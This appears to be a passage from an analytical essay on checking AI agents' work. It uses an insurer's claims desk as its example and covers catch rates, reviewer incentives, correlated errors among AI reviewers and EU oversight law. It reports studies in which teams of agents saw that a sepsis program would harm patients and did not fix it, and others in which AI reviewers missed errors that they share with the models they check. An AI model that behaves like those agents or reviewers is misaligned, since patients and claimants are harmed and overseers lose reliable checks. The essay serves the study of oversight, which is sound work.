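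The hospital evidence applies best when a person gives instructions to an agent. An adjuster can leave out an important fact just as a tired doctor can, and a fixed list of fields would remind her to include it. The evidence applies less well when an agent hands work to a person. A good format prompts a doctor to say when she is unsure about a patient, but an agent that has misread a date will enter the wrong date and fill in every other field correctly. A doctor who relieves another also takes charge of the patient, and both of them know it, whereas an agent has no accountability to pass on. The adjuster is answerable for the whole claim from the start, including the part she did not see.

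### When every agent has only a part

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested what happens when nobody is in charge of the whole program. They asked either a single AI agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, one agent managed the project and assigned a part to each of the eight programmers. All nine used the same model as the single agent. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose what to give up.

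The teams gave up more safety than the single agent did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agent's programs. The gap was about 35 points with two older Opus models and 5 points or less with the two weakest models.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Psychologists first studied it among bystanders in emergencies. To look for it among agents, they had another model read the records of every run and note whether any agent tested the complete program, discovered that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, the teams did all three less often than the single agent.

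Across all five models, single agents caught on average 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The gap shrank to 4 points among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and repair, so these three behaviours account for 84% of it. Accounting for testing and discovery alone reduced the gap only to 17 points. Adding repair attempts removed most of the rest, which suggests that many teams noticed the harm and did not try to fix it. This is weaker evidence of a cause than the comparison between teams and single agents, because the researchers did not control which runs attempted a repair. Whatever made a run careful could have led to both the repair and the better program.

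Diffusion of responsibility explains the sepsis results well, but it only partly explains the results of a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. The teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points, but this time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. The three behaviours consistently explained part of the difference for only one model.

A single agent that writes a whole program carries out a long chain of steps without any hand-offs, and on these tasks it did better than a team with many hand-offs. Adding reviewers to the team did not reliably close the gap, even when their instructions mentioned safety. Giving one agent responsibility for the safety of the whole program, along with a written statement of the safety goals, usually did. So a checkpoint at every hand-off may achieve little if each reviewer looks only at one part of the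 program.

These teams contained no people, all the agents were Claude models, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which earlier work had found a gap. Agents that stay within their assigned part are, in one sense, following instructions. A human programmer might feel freer to raise an alarm, or might be too busy to look. In a mixed team, an adjuster could assume that the agent has checked the dates while the agent leaves them to her. The agents did something similar to each other, but a person can also remember last month's mistake and start checking without being told to.

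The results apply most directly to an insurer that gives recording and document collection to two separate agents. The second agent might notice that the flood came before the policy began, but its task is to collect documents. This hand-off divides responsibility, as any hand-off does, but no person sees the work as it passes between the agents. If the insurer had handed the work to a person instead, that person would have looked at it.

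## When a person checks but misses the error

A reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of errors in an agent's work that she finds. A firm can assign someone to review the work, but the review is effective only if her catch rate is high for the errors that matter. An adjuster who reads every finished file might catch 95% of wrong names but only 20% of wrong flood dates. If wrong names are four times as common as wrong dates, her overall catch rate is 80%, even though she misses most of the wrong dates.

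### How missed errors add up in a chain

Demirer and colleagues assume that the reviewer recognises every failed attempt. The calculation below drops that assumption and is not part of their model. Let q be the chance that the agent's work is right and c the catch rate, and suppose the reviewer accepts all correct work. The share of accepted work that is wrong is then

(1 − q)(1 − c) / (q + (1 − q)(1 − c))

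Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts and the adjuster catches 80% of the failures. If the agent only collects the documents and succeeds nine times in ten, 10 attempts are wrong. The adjuster catches 8 of them and accepts 92 files, of which 2 (2.2%) are wrong. If the agent also records the claim, and succeeds at that step seven times in ten, it gets both steps right in only 63 attempts. The adjuster catches 29.6 of the 37 failures and accepts 70.4 files, of which 7.4 (10.5%) are wrong.

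| Catch rate | Accepted files that are wrong, agent collects only | Accepted files that are wrong, agent records and collects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 2.9% |
| 80% | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| 40% | 6.3% | 26.1% |

To get the longer chain back to 2.2%, she would have to catch 96% of the errors. She would probably catch a smaller share than before, because she does not go back to the record.

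The insurer can't work out the catch rate from the number of files she rejects. If she sends back 8 in 100, the agent may have made 10 errors, of which she missed 2, or 20 errors, of which she missed 12. To find out which, someone has to recheck a sample of the accepted files, or plant known errors and count how many she finds.

### Attention to rare errors

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) raised concerns about people supervising automated industrial plants and aircraft long before AI agents existed. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little was happening on it. She also noted that operators stop monitoring a machine effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, which researchers now call *automation complacency*. Making operators keep a log does not solve the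 problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms can detect faults, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails.

The half-hour limit applies to someone who watches an agent and waits for trouble. An adjuster reading a file is busier, but she is also looking for something rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling items missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets, which made up 10% of the items.

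This effect could cancel out the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent gets 10 files in 100 wrong and the adjuster catches 80% of the errors, so 2 get past her. If a new model makes half as many errors and her catch rate falls to 60%, 2 still get past her. The problem would be smaller for the long chains that are optimal in Demirer and colleagues' model, because almost two thirds of the attempts fail and the reviewer would hardly expect the work to be right.

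A falling catch rate can also be a sensible choice. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. In the paper's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with if it gets through. A worker who wants to keep the total time down should then check for about 12 minutes if one draft in ten is wrong, which catches 92% of the errors. If one in fifty is wrong, she should check for about 4 minutes and catch 58%. Either way, about 0.85% of the drafts are wrong when she passes them on. The better AI system has saved her eight minutes without making the finished work more accurate.

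The serious loss comes from trusting the AI system too much. If the person checking believes one draft in a hundred is wrong when one in ten is, she checks for less than a minute and catches 15% of the errors. Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, so the result is limited as direct evidence about people. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none at the true rate.

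The closest evidence on people comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants noticed the error in 32 of 71 cases (45%) and fixed it in 28. In 79% of the cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

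In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks, but often their extra checks could not have revealed the error. For example, one program meant to total a member's charges wrongly ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the error but misread it.

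Participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first programs did. They recognised more of the errors in the second half without checking more often. A visible failure seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed half of the hidden errors that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. That last figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. The overall catch rate also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, since participants fixed 8% of the hidden errors in one task and 75% in another.

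People may check more carefully when the work is their own responsibility. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four that did not. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI system's errors when a correction took extra work.

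Showing reviewers more of what an agent did may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. The twelve people who tested it found errors faster, but they were not meaningfully more accurate, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. With so few people, the test could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. In the paper's studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

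### Twice as many changes per reviewer

Even a careful reviewer misses more errors when she has less time for each piece of work. In Lijo's formula, if errors take five minutes to find on average, she misses 20% of them when she checks for eight minutes and 45% when she checks for four.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they each merged, with the help of AI. The developers roughly reached the target after ten months.

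| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that another person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. These figures imply that the number of pull requests that no second person reviewed grew about ninefold. Some of these were still supervised, because the developers who submitted them had read the agent's code themselves.

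Yet developers did not revert (undo) a larger share of changes than before. That would be reassuring if reverts were a good measure of missed errors, but the share of changes that developers revert is the product of three things:

share with an error × share of errors someone discovers × share of discovered errors the team undoes

Suppose 4% of changes contain an error, people discover half of these errors, and the team reverts half of the changes with discovered errors and repairs the rest with new code. The revert rate is then 1%. If the error rate doubles to 8% but people discover only a quarter of the errors, the revert rate is still 1%. This is plausible because people who read less of the code are also less likely to come across its errors later.

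Other figures from the company are mixed. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers submitted an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes as before, compared with 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new code. But in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but say they can't rule out undiscovered defects. Their conclusion is fair because the revert rate counts only some of the errors that reviewers miss.

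The study also did not measure how many errors reviewers caught. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without a comment. AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month, so reviewers do not seem to have approved them without checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested the effect of time pressure directly, in pathology. Experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's advice. Time pressure did not make them more likely to abandon a correct judgement for wrong advice, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

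*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations and found that human review declined as signs of AI-written code increased. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of change, including changes with no sign of AI. This suggests that busy reviewers cut back on all review, whether or not they trusted AI-written code.

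Firms can respond by giving the review to AI as well, as the company in He's study largely did. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that growing volume leads teams to adopt AI reviewers, but the study found no evidence that this removes the problem.

AI reviewers miss errors too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether language models notice when a doctor's note leaves out something from the consultation. At a usable rate of false alarms, the best method caught a little over a third of the notes with an omission. The methods that worked best first listed the facts in the conversation, then looked for each one in the note. A person reviewing a claim could do the same by starting from the claimant's form instead of the agent's file.

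### Reviewers who no longer do the work

In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people with more programming skill fixed more of the hidden errors, while experience with agents made no difference. Beginners fixed 17% of the errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The groups at either end had only six and seven people, but the order is what one would expect, since a reviewer needs to know what could go wrong to test for it.

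People usually learn to find errors by doing the work themselves. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The group with the assistant scored about 4 points lower on average out of 27 and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to solve them alone.

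Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while those who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. Two people who let it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may have been better learners to begin with. People also took the quiz right after the tasks, so it measured how much they learned in an hour rather than how much skill experts lose over years.

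Evidence on lost skill is scarcer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that tested it directly. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues, looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detection system and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods and was not randomised, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain part of the drop.

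Bainbridge warned of such losses. Automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and later operators would not have those skills. She suggested letting operators take manual control briefly in every shift. The insurer could likewise have its adjusters record and calculate a few claims a week themselves. It would have to start before it saw a problem, because an adjuster who is losing her skill sends fewer files back, which makes the agent appear to be improving.

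### Rewards for work that a firm can count

How much care a reviewer takes also depends on what her employer rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why firms often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers would respond to a bonus. Most jobs include several tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the rest.

A simplified version of their argument goes as follows. A worker is willing to work T minutes a day for a fixed wage. She spends x minutes on work that the firm can count and T − x on work that it can't. If the firm adds a bonus of b for each minute's worth of counted work, she earns

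wage + b × x

Every minute she moves to the counted work earns her b more and takes no extra effort. Unless she has another reason to do the uncounted work, she stops doing it, however small b is. A firm that needs both kinds of work should therefore set b to zero. If the two kinds of work compete less directly for her effort, a small bonus may be worthwhile.

With two workers, the firm can do better. It can give one of them all the counted work and a large bonus, which makes her work harder without causing her to neglect anything. The other does the uncounted work for a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom therefore advise firms to group tasks by how easy they are to measure, even if the workers are equally good at all of them.

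An adjuster who earns a bonus for every payment she calculates has a reason to hurry when she reviews the agent's files. Following this advice, the insurer would give the reviews to someone on a fixed wage. But if it paid that reviewer per file, separating the jobs would achieve nothing, because reviewing more files and reviewing them carefully would still compete within the same task. At v minutes per file, the reviewer gets through T/v files and earns b × T/v, so she always earns more by spending less time on each. Suppose she gets $1 a file and finds errors at the rate in Lijo's formula, with k at 5 minutes. Cutting her time from eight minutes a file to two would raise her pay from $7.50 to $30 an hour and lower the share of errors she catches from 80% to 33%.

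The insurer could pay a separate reviewer a fixed wage or measure her care directly by planting errors in the files. A bonus for each file she rejects would work less well, since she could earn it by rejecting good files. She would also know less about each case than the adjuster and get no practice at the work she is checking.

The company that He and colleagues studied counted merged pull requests towards its target, and reviewing a colleague's code did not add to an engineer's own total. The typical reviewer still commented on as many pull requests as before, although the simple version of the argument predicts a fall. Professional pride or the company's rules may have kept careful review going. Reviewers did not review more as the volume of pull requests grew, but a lack of time would explain that as well as the target does.

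### When AI helps people find errors

AI can also help people catch more errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check the paperwork in debt cases where the debtor has not responded to the court. With the assistant, they worked faster and made 62% fewer errors in judging the balance owed, 48% fewer on the debtor's address, and 47% fewer on the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. The task resembles checking an insurance file, since both involve comparing dates, names and amounts across documents.

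*Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that, in randomised trials of bowel examinations, doctors with AI have consistently detected more adenomas and missed fewer. The gain is largest for very small growths, and nobody has yet shown that it prevents deaths from cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* adds that more recent studies of everyday practice have questioned the benefit. The randomised trials are compatible with the Polish results, because the same doctors can find more adenomas with AI and fewer without it.

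AI advice does not always improve an expert's decisions. In the pathology study, it moved experts' judgements across an important threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting 29 wrong judgements and overturning 38 right ones. Even when a person does better with an AI system than without it, the person may be adding little to what the system would achieve alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly outperform the AI system alone.

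In all these studies, AI helped people examine something that no AI system had produced, such as a court file or a tissue sample. When an agent has done the work, a second AI system helps most if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the adjuster alone catches 60% of the agent's errors and a second system flags half of them. If the two miss errors independently and she acts on every flag, together they catch 80%. Her catch rate could fall to 20% before the pair did worse than she did alone. But if both systems misread the same handwriting, the second catches none of those errors, and she may check the dates less carefully because she believes the system has checked them. A tool that shows the claimant's handwritten flood date beside the date in the record avoids this problem, because the adjuster reads the handwriting herself.

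## Where a check pays for itself and who bears the cost of omitting it

A tool that shows the claimant's handwriting beside the agent's record makes the adjuster's check better, but the check still takes her time. A checkpoint pays for itself if

k < e × c × L

Here k is the cost of checking one piece of work, e is the probability that it contains an error, and c is the catch rate, which should exclude errors that a later check would catch anyway. L is the damage that a caught error would have done, minus the cost of correcting it.

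Suppose the agent requests documents for the wrong day in 5% of claims. The adjuster's check costs $1 per file and catches 80% of these errors. Each uncaught error costs the insurer $20 in repeated work and the claimant $40 in lost time and late repairs.

| Losses that count | Loss per error | Value of a check | Cost of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer's | $20 | $0.80 | $1 |
| The insurer's and the claimant's | $60 | $2.40 | $1 |

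An insurer that looks only at its own costs skips the check. Skipping it saves the insurer $2,000 over 10,000 files and costs its claimants $16,000. The insurer would start checking only if an error cost it more than $25.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a simpler version of this rule for factory parts, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains. Assuming inspection finds every defect, a manufacturer should inspect all parts if the share of bad ones exceeds k/L, and none if it is lower. In one example, a television maker tested every circuit for 30 cents, while a bad circuit cost $30 to repair later. Testing would have paid if more than one circuit in 100 was bad, but only 1.5 in 10,000 were, so the company wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 per television. In a department store where a mistake cost $500 to correct, a 25-cent check on every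 transaction paid even though only one in 1,000 was wrong.

Deming also assumed that a final test stops every bad product before it leaves. The claims desk has no such test, so its errors can reach people outside the firm.

### Errors that may go unchecked

Many of an agent's errors are not worth checking for, even when everyone's losses are counted. If the agent files a repair bill under the wrong heading, the adjuster moves it when she opens the file, which costs perhaps 50 cents of her time. With the same error and catch rates, a $1 check on the headings would save 2 cents on average.

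Even a reversible error can do lasting harm if no one notices it while it is easy to undo, so Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible does not show that firms can safely ignore the rest. The adjuster can correct a wrong flood date in seconds while the file is open. Once the refusal letter has gone out, the error stands unless the claimant appeals. The same mistake can therefore justify a check just before the letter is sent but not one earlier in the chain. If a wrong letter costs $2,000, a $1 check that catches 80% of errors saves more than it costs even when only one letter in 1,000 is wrong.

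### When the loss falls on someone else

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a model of an economy of agents around this conflict between private and total losses. Each firm chooses a budget B for checking that minimises

C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × A

C(B) is the cost of checking, A is the amount of work agents do, and s(B) is the share of that work the firm can verify with a budget of B. τ is how closely the agents do what people intend, and ℓ is the price the firm pays for harm from unverified work. The firm spends more on checking if it uses more agents or if ℓ rises, and less if its agents are better aligned. In the extreme case where ℓ is zero, it checks as little as it can, but most firms lose some money or customers through their errors.

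In the example above, the insurer bears a third of the total loss. It would begin to check if it bore 42%, so a law could get it to check without making it pay for the whole loss. But Catalini and colleagues point out that a firm that works out how to verify agents' work creates tools and precedents that its competitors can use for free. Even a firm that pays for all its own errors may therefore invest too little in better methods.

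Wrongful refusals are a harder case, because the insurer gains from them. If it refuses a valid claim for $5,000, it keeps the money unless the claimant objects. If one claimant in ten objects and gets paid, the insurer gains $4,500 on average from each wrongful refusal, so a check that catches these refusals costs it money. To cancel the gain, a court would have to add a penalty of $45,000, nine times the claim, each time a claimant succeeded.

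The insurer owed the claimant the $5,000, so her loss is the one to count. Adding up everyone's losses would hide it, because the insurer gains what she loses. Reputation and regulators restrain insurers from profiting this way, but an insurer that studies only its own costs has no reason to look for such errors.

### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a firm take other people's losses into account only if those people notice the losses and claim for them. If claimants could recover their $40, the insurer would start checking once more than one in eight did so, because its average loss per error would then exceed $25. That rate seems achievable when the mistake is obvious, but much less likely when a claimant waits three extra weeks and never learns that the agent asked for the wrong documents.

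Liability insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to check. A firm that pays the same premium whether or not it checks its agents' work loses much of its reason to check. Lowering the premium when the firm checks more restores that reason, but someone has to estimate how much the checks achieve. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes traditional insurers withdrawing from AI risks by writing broad exclusions into their policies, and links this to systems whose risks change faster than insurers can recalculate them. A firm without cover keeps its incentive to check as long as it can afford to pay for the harm it causes.

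Catalini and colleagues expect suppliers to compete by guaranteeing results, for example by selling correct payment calculations and compensating customers for mistakes. This should work best when customers can verify the results. *Redrawing the AI Map* argues that agents make it cheaper to combine work from different suppliers without making it equally cheap to defend the combined result. An insurer that cannot tell whether a coverage decision it bought was right would also struggle to prove the supplier wrong.

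### Cheaper and better-aimed checks

A firm can also audit one file in twenty at random, which cuts the average cost of checking from $1 to 5 cents per file but catches only 4% of the errors. If every file is equally likely to be wrong, checking only some of them is never the cheapest way to remove errors, because whenever one check saves more than it costs, so does the next.

An audit is valuable for what the firm learns from it. At an error rate of 5%, an audit of 400 files would typically find between 8 and 24 errors, so the insurer would probably notice if a new model doubled the rate. SPC for Excel recommends some inspection even where the rule favours none, because the rule works only while the share of defects is stable. Audits are much worse at finding rare disasters. If one file in 10,000 contains a ruinous error, an audit of 400 has about a 4% chance of including one. People may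 take more care when they expect an audit, but an agent improves only if someone acts on the findings.

Making one person answerable for the whole claim gives her a reason to look at steps that would otherwise be nobody's responsibility. The best evidence comes from the teams of software agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied, where putting one agent in charge of safety usually helped, but those teams contained no people. Being responsible also doesn't give a person more time, and an adjuster who answers for 400 claims a day has little more than a minute for each. Catalini and colleagues add that an expert who signs off a decision charges for the risk of blame as well as for her time, so naming a responsible person can raise k along with c.

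Standard records make each check faster. If a fixed form cut the cost of the adjuster's check from $1 to 75 cents, the check would pay even for an insurer that counts only its own losses. The hospital trials support using standard records, since errors fell while hand-offs took about as long as before. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes logging every step an agent takes, with the policies applied and the decision reached. Nannini and colleagues want records of who had authority over each action and what that person decided. They report that existing governance software mostly documents whole systems instead. A record must also contain evidence beyond the agent's own entries, such as an image of the claimant's form.

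When an agent stops on files it is unsure about, the adjuster can see which ones are more likely to contain errors. Suppose the agent flags 10 files in 100, and these contain three of the five errors. Checking a flagged file is worth $4.80 to the insurer, while checking any other file is worth only 36 cents. The insurer therefore checks the flagged files, whereas without flags it would have checked none. If claimants' losses count too, checking each of the other files is worth $1.07, just enough to justify the check.

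Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes how the company puts its Claude models in ambiguous situations during training and rewards them for pausing instead of making an assumption. An agent still doesn't flag errors it fails to notice, and Anthropic says the field has no rigorous standard test of how reliably agents reveal their uncertainty.

### AI reviewers with the same blind spots

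An AI reviewer costs so little that it can be worth using even if it misses many errors. One that costs 5 cents a file and catches half the errors is worth 50 cents to the insurer. It also makes the adjuster's check less valuable, because fewer errors remain. With 2.5% of files still wrong, her check is worth $1.20 to the insurer and claimants together, still more than it costs. But if the insurer believes that the AI reviewer catches 90% of errors, it will value her check at only 24 cents and drop it, even if it counts claimants' losses as well as its own. Catalini and colleagues call this false confidence, and warn that it grows when the reviewer fails in the same ways as the agent.

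AI models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models acting as judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. The effect was especially strong between models from the same company. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and the models chose among them at random, they would agree a third of the time.

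An AI reviewer from another company helps, but only partly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, using 15 models from five families. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but did not remove the shared blind spot. Using a different type of system may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of AI judge, and the language models repeated nearly all of that judge's confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters who set the standard.

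Song tested reviewers on 30 pieces of code and text by Claude with 150 planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by a different company's model together found only 56.7% of the errors, though this was more than the 42.7% found by two fresh reviews by Claude. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the other company's best model, so that model's ability may explain the gain as well as its independence does. The study is small, and the records of Claude's own reviews lack the raw output.

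An AI reviewer's instructions also affect how many errors it catches. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that two older models caught only a small fraction of 145 planted errors, and that adding one sentence telling them to verify the content roughly doubled their catch rate. An insurer should therefore plant errors to measure its AI reviewer's catch rate before deciding how much its adjusters can leave unread.

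### What Article 14 requires

A law can also require oversight directly. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does so for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* shows the text as of 27 July 2026 and marks no part of it as amended. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to

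- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The measures must also suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which a firm uses it. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. It comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Even then, the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

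None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Its preamble states that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made the burden on firms heavier than expected. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the amendment delayed the sections on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared.

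The claims desk may not fall under Article 14. Nannini and colleagues treat a customer service agent as high-risk if it is part of credit or insurance decisions. But Annex III mentions insurance only for risk assessment and pricing in life and health cover, so an agent that settles flood claims may well be outside it.

For systems it does cover, the Act is concerned with the health, safety and fundamental rights of people outside the firm. Nannini and colleagues contrast this with the international ISO standards, which define risk by its effect on an organisation's own objectives. The Act still leaves out many purely financial losses, such as the claimant's $40.

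### Whether the duty reaches interior steps

Article 14 refers to the system and its output but not to the steps in between. On a narrow reading, an insurer could comply by giving the adjuster the finished file, a stop button and some training. On a broader reading, this oversight is not effective, because she can't monitor for anomalies if nothing she sees shows that a flood date was misread.

Nannini and colleagues favour something close to the broader reading. They argue that a firm must show that oversight took place during use, not just that the system was designed to allow it. But they find no validated method for judging whether oversight is adequate when agents pass work to each other and no person sees the intermediate results. They leave open whether later audits could satisfy Article 14 or whether legislators would have to change it. When they wrote in April 2026, the EU's AI Office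 had published no specific guidance on agents.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) casts doubt on whether the duty, as written, can work for agents, because the duty assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. This objection is strong for an agent that sends hundreds of messages an hour, but weaker for the claims desk, where nothing irreversible needs to happen before the letter.

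On the most plausible reading, Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to detect what goes wrong in interior steps, as far as is proportionate, but does not require a person to look at each one. An insurer could meet that requirement without adding a checkpoint by showing the adjuster the claimant's form beside the agent's record when she reviews the file.

### The case against compulsory review

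A law could go further than Article 14 and require a person to review every step. With five steps per claim and $1 per review, this would add $5 to each claim, most of it spent checking for errors like the misfiled repair bill. Expert review costs more. Catalini and colleagues model the cost of a check as the expert's wage multiplied by how long the results take to appear, divided by her experience. They assume that wages rise faster than experience, so checks by more experienced experts cost more. For example, if doubling an expert's experience multiplies her wage by 2.8, each check costs about 40% more.

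Waiting for a review also has a cost, which falls mostly on the customer. If each file waits a day for the adjuster and the delay costs the claimant $2, the $1 check costs $3 in total, more than the $2.40 it is worth. A rule that covers only agents can also keep less accurate human work in place. Suppose a clerk gets 8% of records wrong and an agent 5%. If the law requires a check that costs as much as making the record, the agent never breaks even. The insurer keeps the clerk, and more errors get through than with an unchecked agent.

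Compulsory review also fails if people approve actions without paying attention. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* argues that sending every action to a person would comply with the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests, which is one reason it lets them approve a whole plan instead. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that such requests blur the roles of user and overseer, so the person who must be suspicious of the work may also be the one who wants it finished. If the adjuster caught only 10% of errors, her check, which costs $1, would be worth only 30 cents to the insurer and claimants combined.

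These objections are strongest against a rule that requires a person to check every step. A narrower rule could require a person to check only refusals, before the letters go out. If 5% of refusals wrongly deny someone $5,000, a check that catches 80% of these errors saves claimants an average of $200 per refusal. Even a reviewer who caught one error in ten would save them $25. The insurer has no financial reason to pay for this check. A regulator could test whether reviewers read the files by planting a few wrongful refusals among them.
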